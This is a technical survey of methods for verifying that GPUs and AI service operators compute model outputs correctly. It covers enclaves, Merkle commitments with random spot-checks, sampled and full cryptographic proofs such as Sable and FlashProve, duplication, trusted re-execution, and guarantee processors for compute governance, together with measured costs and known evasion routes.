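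The team also tampered with the GPU's results 1,000 times for each type of check, changing random entries by at least 0.01. VeriAttn caught every change and raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs of each check. By the Rule of Three, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent. The checks use floating-point numbers and accept mismatches up to twice the largest seen in honest runs. More importantly, testing with random errors does not show what an attacker could achieve with small errors chosen to stay within that tolerance, such as those in Zamir's construction.

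Checking the training of a large language model the way GOAT does would be much harder. The enclave has to receive the whole gradient at every step. For a model with 14 billion weights at two bytes each, the gradient is 28 gigabytes, which would take nearly two seconds to transfer at the 15 gigabytes per second that VeriAttn's test machine achieved. The enclave would then have to update the weights and send them back, and it would need a long time to re-run even one step. Large models also train on many GPUs at once, while GOAT's tests used one.

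*SpliTEE* (2026) uses a similar split only for privacy. It sends a language model's linear operations to the GPU with noise added to hide the user's prompt, but assumes that the operator computes everything correctly.

### Weaknesses of the enclave

All these systems fail if an attacker can see inside the enclave and learn Slalom's secret vectors or GOAT's random choices. If an attacker extracted the key an enclave uses to prove its identity, ordinary software could pose as the enclave and report that every check had passed.

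Tramèr and Boneh considered most timing and memory-access leaks a minor concern, because a neural network performs the same operations whatever its input. They were more worried about Spectre, a type of attack that exploits how processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. Other researchers had already shown that Spectre weakened SGX's security, and Tramèr and Boneh thought a truly secure solution might require changes to the processor's design.

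Newer enclaves solved the memory shortage partly by weakening the memory's protection. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the original SGX encrypted its memory and used a tree of checksums to detect tampering. The later server versions replaced this with a simpler encryption that can cover terabytes. However, it always turns the same data at the same place in memory into the same ciphertext. An attack called TEE.Fail exploits this repetition using a device placed between the processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the operator of a data centre always has.

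An enclave with more memory can still be too slow. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that enclaves on ordinary processors cannot read memory quickly enough for 70-billion-weight models, and recommends GPUs with their own enclaves. Slow memory reads affect Slalom's check less because it reads only the short vectors s and Ws, but an enclave that re-runs whole steps has to read all the weights.

Nvidia builds enclave protection into its data-centre GPUs, including the H100 and H200. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the processor and the GPU agree on a secret key and encrypt everything that passes between them. Several companies sell access to language models running on GPUs protected this way. A client who distrusts only the company operating the machines may not need a separate check of the GPU's arithmetic. The protection does not help a client who suspects the GPU itself, because it depends on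 the same manufacturer and chip.

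## Experiments with committed intermediate results and random challenges

The enclaves in Slalom and GOAT sit in the same computer as the GPU and receive its results directly, so the operator cannot change a result afterwards. Sending everything to a remote client would be slow, because even a short run of a language model produces tens of millions of intermediate results. In four prototypes from 2026, the operator instead sends a short commitment to all the results, and only then learns which of them it has to reveal or prove.

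### Why the commitment has to come first

An operator that knew in advance which steps would be checked could do the advertised computation for only those steps. It would not even need the right inputs. To pass a check on layer 20, for example, it could make up an input, multiply it by the correct weights and report the product, because the check tests only whether the output follows from the input.

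If the operator commits first, it has to fix every layer's input and output before it knows which layers the client will check. The commitment contains each value only once, as both the output of one layer and the input of the next. If the operator invents an input to layer 20, it therefore also invents the output of layer 19, and the client may check layer 19 instead.

A single hash of all the data would fix the results, but the client would need all the data to check one value against it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the data in stages. With eight values, the operator hashes each value, then combines the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get four, does the same to get two, and hashes the last two together to get the root. The root is the commitment, and with a common hash function it is 32 bytes long.

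To open the third value, the operator sends it with three hashes: the hash of the fourth value, the combined hash of values 1 and 2, and the combined hash of values 5 to 8. The client hashes the third value, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. A different third value would give a different root. Doubling the number of values adds one hash to each opening, so opening one of a million values takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

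### Commit, challenge, open, check

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, use Merkle trees in this way to check neural networks. They assume that someone trustworthy has already published a Merkle root for the model's weights, so the client can recognise the right weights without storing the model. Each request then takes four steps:

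1. **Commit.** The operator runs the model, builds a Merkle tree over the activations, and sends the client the answer and the root.
2. **Challenge.** The client replies with a random number, which determines the neurons to check. A neuron here is one entry in a layer's list of activations.
3. **Open.** The operator reveals the activation of each chosen neuron, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them, together with the hashes that link all of these to the two roots.
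4. **Check.** The client verifies the hashes, recomputes each chosen activation and compares it with the one the operator committed to.

For neuron j, the client tests whether

a_j = σ(Σ w_ij a_i),

where the sum runs over every neuron i that feeds into j, w_ij is the weight connecting them and σ is the layer's simple operation.

The team timed this on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The record consisted of 192 tables of 64 × 4,096 numbers, about 50 million in all. The team hashed each row rather than each number, which suits the check because recomputing a neuron takes a whole row of inputs. Committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds on a GPU, and each opening took about 0.007 milliseconds. The client received about 3.4 megabytes and checked them in 12 milliseconds, whereas a full cryptographic proof for the same model took the same computer several minutes.

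### Random neurons and random paths

Anchuri and colleagues found that the simplest sample, a few neurons drawn from anywhere in the network, worked poorly. When they compared two models, the differences usually showed up only in the late layers, so a check on an early neuron would probably pass even if the final answer was wrong.

The client therefore checks a path of neurons, starting with a random one in the output layer, then picking one of the neurons that feed into it, and continuing back to the input. Every path includes a check in each layer and ends at the client's own request, which the operator cannot change. If every neuron in a layer feeds into every neuron in the next, following a path is the same as drawing one random neuron from each layer. Following a path also saves some data, because the row that the operator opens for one check already contains the next neuron on the path.

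The team first tried to tell apart two image classifiers with the same ResNet-18 design, one that distinguished dogs from cats and one that distinguished dogs from squirrels. Both processed 3,522 photographs of dogs, and the team drew 50 paths for each photograph. For each neuron on a path, they computed its activation twice with the first model's weights, once from the first model's inputs to that layer and once from the second model's. The difference between the two activations, averaged along each path, was at least 0.070 on all 176,100 paths.

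The language-model test was harder because it compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version it was made from, and their weights differ by only about 5 per cent. Over 25 texts, the average difference rose from 0.013 in the first of the model's 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last. A client could therefore distinguish the two if rounding differences between honest runs were well below 0.013.

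These differences measure how far the second model's activations are from the honest ones, which the client never sees. The client instead checks whether a value follows from its inputs under the advertised weights. A value can be far from the honest one and still pass, like every value computed from the false 24 in the earlier example. This probably matters little when an operator swaps the whole model, because most of the other model's activations would fail that check.

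The team tried to forge activations that would make a wrong answer look like the advertised model's work. They adjusted values repeatedly in small steps, worked backwards from the desired answer, and altered a genuine answer and then changed the activations to fit. All these attempts failed, in that the forged activations stayed measurably different from the honest ones. The smallest difference across about 3.5 million paths through Llama-2-7B was 0.373.

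In a toy three-layer network, no forgery came within 0.001 of the honest values in every layer, but all of them came within 0.308. A loose tolerance could therefore let forgeries through. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

Their guarantee is therefore limited. They argue that the method detects an operator who runs a different model, provided that its answers differ substantially from those of the advertised one. If the operator alters a single neuron, checking one path finds the change with a probability of at most 1/N, where N is the number of neurons in the widest layer, or 0.024 per cent for a layer of 4,096 neurons. As with any single false result, a 95 per cent chance of finding it requires checking about 95 per cent of the layer. Even a few openings reveal some of the layer's weights, and checking this many would require the operator to send nearly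 all of them.

The same paper describes another protocol for a client that can send the request to two servers, at least one of them honest. If their answers differ, the client repeatedly halves the part of the computation in which their records first diverge, until it reaches a single step that it can check itself. For a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds. The protocol is certain to settle the dispute even if only one step is false, but it requires running the model twice.

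### Checking the layers that matter most

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, sample layers and then individual entries within them. They use the model's weights to score how strongly each layer is likely to affect the answer, and the client checks the layers with the highest scores that fit its budget. In each chosen layer it recomputes k random entries. If a layer contains false results, the chance of catching them is at least

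p × [1 − (1 − ρ)^k],

where p is the chance that the client chooses that layer and ρ is the share of its entries that are wrong by more than the tolerance. Checking more entries cannot raise this bound above p. If the client chooses a layer half the time and 10 per cent of its entries are false, 29 entries give a detection probability of about 48 per cent, and no number of entries guarantees more than 50.

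An operator who knows the scores can cheat in the layers that the client never checks. The client can prevent this by sometimes choosing layers at random, after the operator has committed. The team simulated attacks by an operator who knew the client's policy:

| How the client chooses layers | Attacks that escaped and changed the answer | All attacks that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Always at random | 10.6% | 19.8% |
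| By score half the time, otherwise at random | 5.4% | 35.1% |
| Always by score | 4.0% | 100% |

The best policy depends on what the client wants to protect. A client who cares only about the answer does best by always using the scores, because the attacks they miss rarely change the answer. But a provider can also save money by skipping work without changing the answer, and choosing at random is much better at catching this.

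Llama-2-13B took 10.2 seconds to produce an answer on an Nvidia A100. Committing to the intermediate results and preparing the openings added 98.6 milliseconds (0.97 per cent), and the client's checks took 12 milliseconds (0.12 per cent). The system detected 96 per cent of the attacks in the main test. It caught 99 per cent of attacks that skipped layers and 90 per cent of those that substituted a model with 4-bit weights.

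Baser and colleagues replace the hashes in a Merkle tree with commitments based on polynomials and call the result a Terkle tree. With about 16.8 million values and 64 branches at each node, they report that checking an opening was 1,416 times faster than with a Merkle tree. That comparison is unfavourable to Merkle trees, because each opening requires 252 hashes with 64 branches but only 24 in an ordinary two-branch tree over the same data. Terkle trees also depend on a one-time setup that uses secret numbers. If the party that ran the setup kept those numbers, the commitments would no longer be binding.

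### Proving a sample of chunks

Lim and Yong's system splits a language model into roughly two chunks per block, which gives 47 chunks for TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) and 163 for Llama-2-70B. For each sampled chunk, the operator supplies a cryptographic proof that the output follows from the input and the registered weights, instead of opening the sampled values for the client to recompute. The client can therefore verify the chunk without having the weights.

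The operator commits to the values at every boundary between chunks. It must always prove the first chunk, which ties the record to the user's text, and the last, which ties it to the answer. The random challenge selects which of the others it must also prove. Lim and Yong ran TinyLlama once on the prompt "The sky is" and proved the same record with five sample sizes. The last column is calculated from the number of chunks and assumes that exactly one of the 45 middle chunks is false.

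| Random chunks | Chunks proved | Time to commit and prove | Proof size | Chance of catching one false chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 62.5 s | 0.08 MB | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 159.1 s | 1.3 MB | 4.4% |
| 5 | 7 | 276.8 s | 1.9 MB | 11.1% |
| 10 | 12 | 324.7 s | 5.3 MB | 22.2% |
| 45 | 47 | 1,256.1 s | 27.2 MB | 100% |

Proving seven of the 47 chunks took 22.0 per cent of the time needed to prove them all. This is inefficient if only one chunk is false, because the chance of detecting it is only 11 per cent. If 22 of the middle chunks were false, the same five random chunks would include at least one of them 97 per cent of the time. Each row is a single measurement and the chunks differ in size, so the times show only roughly how long a given sample takes to prove.

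The test with Llama-2-70B was a single run with room for only eight tokens, on a computer with two terabytes of memory. Checking three random chunks out of 161 gives a 1.86 per cent chance of including a single false chunk, so catching a recurring error with 95 per cent probability takes 160 independent audits. Committing and proving took 21 minutes and verification took 46 seconds, but computing the answer took 13.5 hours because the prototype runs the model in integer arithmetic on a single processor thread. At that speed, 160 audits would take about three months, although better software could shorten this considerably.

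The proof also applies only to the integer version of the model. For TinyLlama, the integer version predicted the same next token as the ordinary 32-bit version about 85 per cent of the time, and its perplexity was 8.5 per cent higher. If a provider serves users from the ordinary version and later runs the integer version for the proof, the proof does not establish how the provider produced the original answer.

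Combining requests reduces the total proving time, because that time depends mostly on the number of weights and hardly on the length of the text. One proof for 12 requests took 182 seconds, while 12 separate proofs would take an estimated 1,188 seconds, about 6.5 times as long. But the combined requests share one random sample, which makes cheating harder to detect. If the same middle chunk were false in every request, a combined proof with two random chunks would catch it 4.4 per cent of the time, less than a ninth of the 42 per cent for 12 separate proofs.

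### Retrying until the sample is favourable

Waiting for a client's challenge is inconvenient if the client is offline or if many people want to check the same proof. A common shortcut is the Fiat–Shamir method, which computes the challenge by hashing the commitment. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the operator proved the right chunks.

The operator can also do this calculation before it sends anything. If the sample includes a false chunk, the operator can change the fabricated data slightly, compute a new commitment and get a new sample. It needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, where p is the detection probability. This works even if the hash function is perfectly secure, because the operator never changes a commitment that someone else has received.

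Lim and Yong ran this attack on their own system, using the small language model GPT-2 with two of the 25 chunks false. They repeated it 200 times for each sample size.

| Random chunks | Detection probability | Average attempts needed | Most attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 23% | 1.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 37% | 1.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.00 | 16 |

Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, so even the longest attack took only a fifth of a second. Raising the detection probability to 99.9 per cent would not help much, since 1,000 attempts take 12.5 seconds. A sample that looks adequate for a single draw may therefore offer almost no protection if the attacker can retry.

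The remedy is a challenge that the operator cannot compute in advance. An independent registry records only one commitment for each request, so the operator gets no second try. The auditor supplies a random number only after the commitment is recorded, or both sides then take one from a public beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. In a test with 2,000 outside challenges and a fixed commitment, a ten-chunk sample missed all the false chunks 34 per cent of the time, close to the 35 per cent the formula predicts.

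Outside randomness works only if the operator is limited to one commitment per request. An operator that could register 100 commitments for the same request could wait for the random number and then present the commitment with the most favourable sample. It could gain the same advantage by choosing which of the beacon's numbers to use, or by resubmitting the request under a new identifier. It might also refuse to answer an unfavourable challenge and blame a technical problem, so the rules must set a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

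Lim and Yong's software accepts outside challenges but does not include the registry. Their timings come from the version that allows retrying. Lim and Yong both work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the system commercially.

### Sampling enough to make retrying hopeless

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the Fiat–Shamir shortcut but makes the sample large enough to withstand 2^64 attempts, or about 18 billion billion. If at least half of the work is false, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it is at most 1 in 2^105. The chance that any of 2^64 attempts succeeds is therefore at most 1 in 2^41, or about one in two trillion.

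The system draws 315 samples, 105 each from the computation on the prompt, the computation that generates the answer, and the choice of each token. With outside randomness, 153 samples are enough for a weaker guarantee, which allows for about a billion attempts and a one-in-a-million chance of error.

This guarantee applies only when at least half of the work in a group is false. Song accepts that a provider could falsify slightly less than half without violating it, though the sample would still catch most such cheating on the first try. If 10 per cent of a group were false, the sampling formula implies that a provider would need about 64,000 attempts on average to get a favourable sample. Extending the full guarantee to groups in which only 10 per cent of the work is false would take 2,073 samples.

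The system samples single operations, such as a matrix product or an attention calculation, and is more likely to draw those that take more computation. The operator serves users in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the proof uses a separate tolerance for each operation, calculated from that operation's inputs. When Song simulated a provider that rounded a model's weights to 8 bits, checks on individual matrix products counted 68 per cent of the work as false. Checks on whole layers counted only 3.3 per cent as false, because rounding errors build up within a layer and require a wide tolerance.

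But small units also created a loophole. Any matrix multiplied by zeros gives zeros, so a provider can skip a layer, record zeros for its inputs and outputs, and pass the checks on its matrix products. In a test that skipped every other layer, the provider saved 38 per cent of the computation, but only 0.01 per cent of the work counted as false. Song therefore counted an operation as false if anything it depends on, up to three stages back, is false. With this rule, at least 38 per cent of the work counted as false. A provider could still evade the rule by zeroing part of the computation at one layer, so that the many layers above are consistent with the zeros. Song's guarantee does not cover this attack.

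An honest provider passes only if its chips round as the tolerance assumes. The check raised no false alarms on 1.85 million blocks of matrix products from five models running on newer Nvidia hardware. In an earlier test, however, a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, let the GPU add up some long sums at lower precision. Three quarters of the results from two kinds of matrix product in one small model fell outside the tolerance, by a factor of up to 31. An honest provider that overlooked this setting would have failed the check.

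The proofs are designed to hide the model's weights, activations and private instructions, and they take far longer to produce than openings that reveal this data. For a text of 152 tokens and a model with only 0.6 billion weights, a proof with 315 samples took 65 minutes to produce on a consumer GPU and was 150 megabytes. A proof from a later version, with 153 samples, took 7.5 minutes on a workstation GPU and was about 8 megabytes. The operator sends the answer first and produces the proof in the background, so the user does not have to wait for it.

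## Measured costs of full verification

Spot-checking can miss a false result, so it is only worth using if checking every step takes many more resources. A verifier can check every step by repeating the work on a second fast chip, repeating it on slower trusted processors, or requiring the operator to prove the results mathematically.

### A second copy of the same chip

The simplest method is to give two accelerators the same input and compare their outputs. This doubles the hardware and energy but adds almost no delay, because both chips run at once and the trusted processor only has to compare the answers. If both chips add in the same fixed order and their answers differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. A third chip could identify the wrong answer by majority vote, but this would take three times the hardware and energy of a single chip.

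Two chips of the same design may also contain the same Trojan. The same input can then trigger it in both, so they return the same false answer and the comparison passes. Buying the second chip from another manufacturer helps only if the two companies do not collude, and Kalayappan and Sarangi, in *SecCheck*, consider that assumption too risky for critical systems. Chips from different manufacturers may also round differently, in which case the comparison needs a tolerance.

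### Many slow processors behind one fast chip

Kalayappan and Sarangi instead re-run the work on trusted processors. A single trusted processor repeating every step in order would take as long as doing the work without the fast chip. Their design avoids most of that wait by using the fast chip's results to start checking later steps before those results have been verified.

*SANNA* (Poptani, Mittal and colleagues) applies this to neural networks by checking the layers in parallel. Suppose a network has four layers, and each takes 1 second on the accelerator and 5 seconds on a trusted processor. One trusted processor would need 20 seconds for the whole network. With four, the first starts on layer 1 immediately, and the second starts on layer 2 after 1 second, using the accelerator's result for layer 1. The third starts after 2 seconds and the fourth after 3, so the last check ends after 8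 seconds. The trusted processors still do 20 seconds of work in total.

This covers every step because layer 1 starts from an input the verifier already has. If the verifier's recomputed output for layer 1 matches the accelerator's, the check on layer 2 also started from a correct input, and the same holds for each later layer. If the outputs differ, the system discards every check that started from the false result and restarts from the value the trusted processor computed.

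Kalayappan and Sarangi simulated trusted processors checking the work of untrusted ones that ran twice as fast. With two or more trusted processors, checked programs typically took 10 to 17 per cent longer than unchecked ones. With only one, they took 19 to 33 per cent longer. The programs were small, usually with fewer than ten tasks, and some tasks had answers that were easier to check than to find.

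Poptani and colleagues measured their version on single-board computers with ARM processors. A fast core on one board stood in for the untrusted chip, and up to eight slow cores on other boards were the trusted processors. For six image-recognition networks, checked runs were on average 4 to 6 per cent slower than unchecked ones. The cores behind those averages were fairly similar in speed, with the trusted cores alone only 44 to 81 per cent slower than the fast core. In the hardest case, a trusted core took 9.7 times as long as the fast one to run VGG16, and using eight trusted cores reduced that to 1.8 times.

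The gap between a GPU and an ordinary processor is much larger. Tramèr and Boneh would have needed about 56 of their enclaves to re-run every MobileNet image at their GPU's pace. Checking layers in parallel shortens the wait for each answer but does not reduce the total work.

### Holding back unchecked output

*Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes TrustGuard, a design that checks individual instructions rather than layers. A small trusted chip called the Sentry sits on the only path between a computer and the outside world. The untrusted processor sends the Sentry the results of the instructions it runs. The Sentry repeats the instructions and holds back each output until it has confirmed everything the output depends on. Because the Sentry receives the intermediate values in advance, it can check several instructions at once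 and so run at a lower clock speed than the processor.

In simulations, the Sentry ran at half the processor's clock speed and checked eight instructions at a time. Programs ran about 15 per cent slower, and the whole system used 41 per cent more energy, whereas a second processor would have added at least 100 per cent. Checking only two instructions at a time raised the slowdown to 42 per cent. The Sentry's design took 3,543 lines of code, compared with 7,270 for a simple processor and more than 15,000 for faster ones. A smaller design is easier to inspect and formally verify.

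TrustGuard does not stop a sabotaged processor from shutting down or from leaking secrets through the timing of correct outputs. It would also be hard to extend to a GPU. The simulated processor had one core, and its link to the Sentry already carried 9.2 gigabytes per second on average. Zhang and colleagues expect that giving every core of a larger processor its own Sentry would take an infeasible amount of bandwidth, and a GPU has thousands of arithmetic units.

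### How a proof exposes one false step

A cryptographic proof moves most of the extra work to the untrusted side. It works because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. For example, the straight line that equals 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1 is 3 + 2x. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 3 + 3x, which differs from the first line everywhere except at x = 0, so comparing the two at a random point from a large range would almost certainly reveal the change. A longer list of numbers defines a polynomial with more variables, and changing one number again changes the polynomial's value at almost every point.

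Many proofs use this property through the sum-check protocol, which verifies a claimed total. Suppose the operator claims that 2, 3, 5 and 4 add up to 15, when the true total is 14. The four numbers define a polynomial g(x, y) with g(0, 0) = 2, g(0, 1) = 3, g(1, 0) = 5 and g(1, 1) = 4.

1. The operator must send the line h(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), and the verifier tests whether h(0) + h(1) equals the claimed total. The true line, 5 + 4x, gives 14. To get 15, the operator sends a false line, such as 5 + 5x.
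2. The verifier picks a random x, say 7. The false line gives 40 and the true one gives 33, so the operator now has to defend the false claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 40.
3. The operator must send the line k(y) = g(7, y). The true line is 23 − 13y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 33. The operator therefore sends another false line, such as 23 − 6y, whose values add up to 40.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, and computes g(7, 5) itself. The answer is −42, but the operator's line gives −7, so the verifier rejects the claim.

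After each false claim, the operator must make another, unless the random number chosen is a point where the true and false polynomials agree. With n variables, polynomials of degree d and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the probability that a false total goes undetected is at most nd/p. Checking a sum of a million numbers takes 20 rounds.

Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017), in *SafetyNets*, used this protocol to check whole neural networks. Suppose a layer multiplies its weights W by its inputs Y to give Z. If z, w and y are the polynomials that these matrices define, then for random points q and r,

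z(q, r) = Σ_j w(q, j) × y(j, r).

The left side depends on every entry of Z, like the projection in a Freivalds check. The right side is a sum, so the sum-check protocol can reduce it to one value of w and one value of y. The verifier computes the value of w from the known weights. The value of y depends on the previous layer, so the verifier repeats the process backwards through the network until it reaches the input. The verifier never reads the intermediate results, but if the final answer is false, the operator has to defend a false claim at every stage.

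### From small networks to 32 billion weights

On networks with three or four layers that recognised handwritten digits and speech, producing a SafetyNets proof added less than 5 per cent to the server's work. Checking the proof was 8 to 80 times faster for the client than running the network, and the client and server exchanged less than 8 kilobytes. However, the protocol could handle only additions and multiplications, so the hidden layers had to square their numbers instead of using the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The client also had to go through all the weights once, so it saved work only by checking many inputs together.

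A year earlier, Wahby and colleagues had designed a fast untrusted chip and a slow trusted chip that checked its work, using a proof of the same family. For some computations, the pair performed at least as well as the trusted chip would have alone. Those computations had a regular structure of additions and multiplications, which suits this type of proof.

Language models also need operations such as rounding and exponentials, which are not simple polynomials. Proof systems handle these with lookups, which show that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table. Anchuri and colleagues report that in 2024 a system called zkLLM used lookups to prove the computations of models with up to 13 billion weights in about 15 minutes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) later did this for GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights, in under 25 seconds. Proofs can be slow even for short texts.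 *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger version, using only 16 tokens and 32 processor threads.

Two systems released in November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which is separate from Song's similarly named system. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) compares both new systems with zkLLM. The last column of the table shows the proving time divided by the number of weights used per token and by the number of tokens. A picosecond is a trillionth of a second.

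| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Picoseconds per weight and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 texts of 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 0.75 |

By this measure, Sable is 40 to 44 times faster than zkLLM in these tests, but it ran on a GPU with 3.5 times as many cores and a higher clock speed. zkLLM and FlashProve also hide the model's weights, which Sable does not do. FlashProve's default proof checks only one generated token, while Sable's checks the whole reply. Llama 4 Maverick has 401 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token.

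Anchuri and colleagues estimate that producing such proofs typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original task. The new systems are well below that. Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, or about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit version on ordinary software. Song reports that producing a FlashProve proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the prompt, and Pogorelec (2026) reports 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The Sable and FlashProve ratios use different baselines, so they do not show which system is more efficient.

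The remaining cost comes from how much detail a proof has to cover. For 4,096 tokens, Sable commits to 117 billion numbers and makes 108 billion lookups. It also has to prove that no sum exceeds the prime it calculates with, because a false equation can be true modulo a prime. For example, 5 + 3 equals 1 modulo 7. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the proof costs 6.4 cents, while computing the answer costs about 0.13 cents. The verifier does not need the weights and takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core.

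The proofs in Sable and FlashProve, like Lim and Yong's sampled proofs, cover only an integer version of the model. A provider can serve that version, but its answers may be worse. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same next token as most likely as the original did 86.3 per cent of the time, and its perplexity was 8.3 per cent higher. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it scored 81.8 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent for the original.

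### The same workload under each method

The table's comparison assumes a model with 2,000 weight matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 34 billion weights, processing 4,096 tokens. Each matrix product is the input to the next. The accelerator performs about 275 trillion operations and produces 34 billion entries of two bytes each. One spot-check in the table recomputes 299 random entries, and the other recomputes 1 per cent of all entries.

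| Method | Extra work for the accelerator | Work for the trusted processor | Data it must read | Chance of catching one false value | Chance of catching a 1% false fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 100%, on a second chip | Comparing two outputs | 67 MB | Certain if the output changes; zero if both chips make the same error | Same as for one false value |
| Trusted re-execution | None | 275 trillion operations | 134 GB | Certain | Certain |
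| Freivalds check on every product | None | 0.2 trillion operations | 134 GB | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| Cryptographic proof | 50 times the original work | 18.8 seconds on one core | 141 MB | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| Spot-check of 1% of entries | At least 1% | 2.7 trillion operations | 134 GB | 1% | Almost certain |
| Spot-check of 299 entries | About 1% | 2.4 million operations | 5 MB | 1 in 112 million | 95% |

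The figures in the proof row are Solberg's measurements on Qwen2.5-32B, which is about the same size as the hypothetical model but has a different structure. The 1 per cent for committing to the results comes from Baser and colleagues' measurements on Llama-2-13B. The other figures are calculated. They assume exact arithmetic and 31-bit random numbers for the Freivalds checks, and they exclude attention, the simple operations between products, and the hashes needed to open a commitment. The table omits the slowdowns for SecCheck, SANNA and TrustGuard because they come from ordinary processor cores running much smaller tasks.

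Recomputing 1 per cent of the entries takes about 14 times as many operations as running a Freivalds check on every product, and it would miss a single false value 99 per cent of the time. It also needs nearly all the input data, because such a large random sample uses practically every row and column. Sampling this many entries therefore makes sense only where a Freivalds check works poorly, such as for errors small enough to fall within its tolerance.

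The small sample's main advantage is that it needs little data. At the 15 gigabytes per second VeriAttn's test machine achieved, moving 134 gigabytes to the trusted processor would take about 9 seconds, while Solberg's GPU processed a similar workload in under 2 seconds. Storing projections of the weights in advance would halve the transfer, but the transfer would still take longer than the computation. Slalom's speed-ups are consistent with this because they are relative to an enclave working alone.

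A cryptographic proof needs about a thousandth of the data but makes the accelerator do 50 times the original work. Proving only a sample of the steps, as Lim and Yong do, reduces that work, but a single false step can again go undetected.

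## A chip-level design: a small processor beside each accelerator

Moving data to a trusted processor can take longer than the accelerator's computation. One way to shorten the transfer is to give each accelerator its own small trusted processor. Petrie and Aarne described such a design in an April 2025 report for ARIA, a British government research agency. They call the small chip a guarantee processor and propose sealing it and the accelerator in an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. The full design has not yet been built.

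### Showing that the declared workload ran

The guarantee processor is meant to show that a developer ran the workload it declared. A developer might claim that a data centre spends 80 per cent of its computing on answering users and 20 per cent on training, when all of it is going to one large training run. The guarantee processor would check such claims inside the enclosure and sign a certificate that gives only the verdict, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that the processor could replace a neutral inspector, whom rival states would struggle to agree on.

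A single accelerator does much the same matrix multiplications whatever the workload, so watching it alone reveals little. The guarantee processor therefore needs a compute graph, which records each operation and the data it used and produced. The developer can declare the whole graph in advance or declare each operation as the accelerator performs it. Declaring the graph in advance doesn't work for models that choose their next step while running, such as mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Petrie and Aarne recommend concentrating research on declaring operations as they are performed.

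For each declared operation, the guarantee processor would do the following:

1. It reads the declaration, which names the operation and the blocks of memory that hold its inputs and output.
2. It picks a random portion of the output.
3. It reads that portion from the accelerator's memory, together with the inputs that produced it.
4. It recomputes the portion and compares the two versions.
5. It adds the operation to a log, so that software can later test the whole graph against the agreed rule.

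Recomputation can't catch undeclared operations, but they might cause inconsistencies in other measurements. Petrie and Aarne suggest checking power use, timing and the instructions sent to the accelerator.

### Where to put the processor

Petrie and Aarne compare several places to put the processor. These differ in how directly the processor can read the accelerator's data and how much help it needs from the accelerator's manufacturer.

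| Location | What the processor can read | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Network card | Traffic between servers, and accelerator memory through a link | Other components handle the memory reads |
| Memory stack | Weights and activations directly | Current stacks have little or no computing ability |
| Separate chiplet beside the accelerator | Depends on its connections | Little space, and a new chip package |
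| Accelerator die | The chip's internal state | Needs the manufacturer's co-operation, and outsiders cannot easily inspect it |

They consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to start. It already sits on the path between servers, and data-centre owners can replace it without redesigning the accelerator. Amazon, for example, uses its own network cards with Nvidia's accelerators. Changing the accelerator die would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to alter the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI work.

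Putting the checking circuit on the accelerator's die is also a poor choice for a verifier who distrusts the accelerator's manufacturer, because the same factory would make both. A separate chip avoids this problem. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and settle disagreements by majority vote.

### How large the processor would have to be

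A GPU contains many copies of a unit called a streaming multiprocessor. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to double-check the work of one of these units. By their count, a Blackwell chip has 192 of them, so the guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

According to Nvidia, the full GB202, the graphics chip used in the GeForce RTX 5090, has 192 units. Nvidia lists 160 for the data-centre version, Blackwell Ultra. One unit is therefore 1/160 of the data-centre chip, and matching it takes 20 per cent more computing power than Petrie and Aarne estimated.

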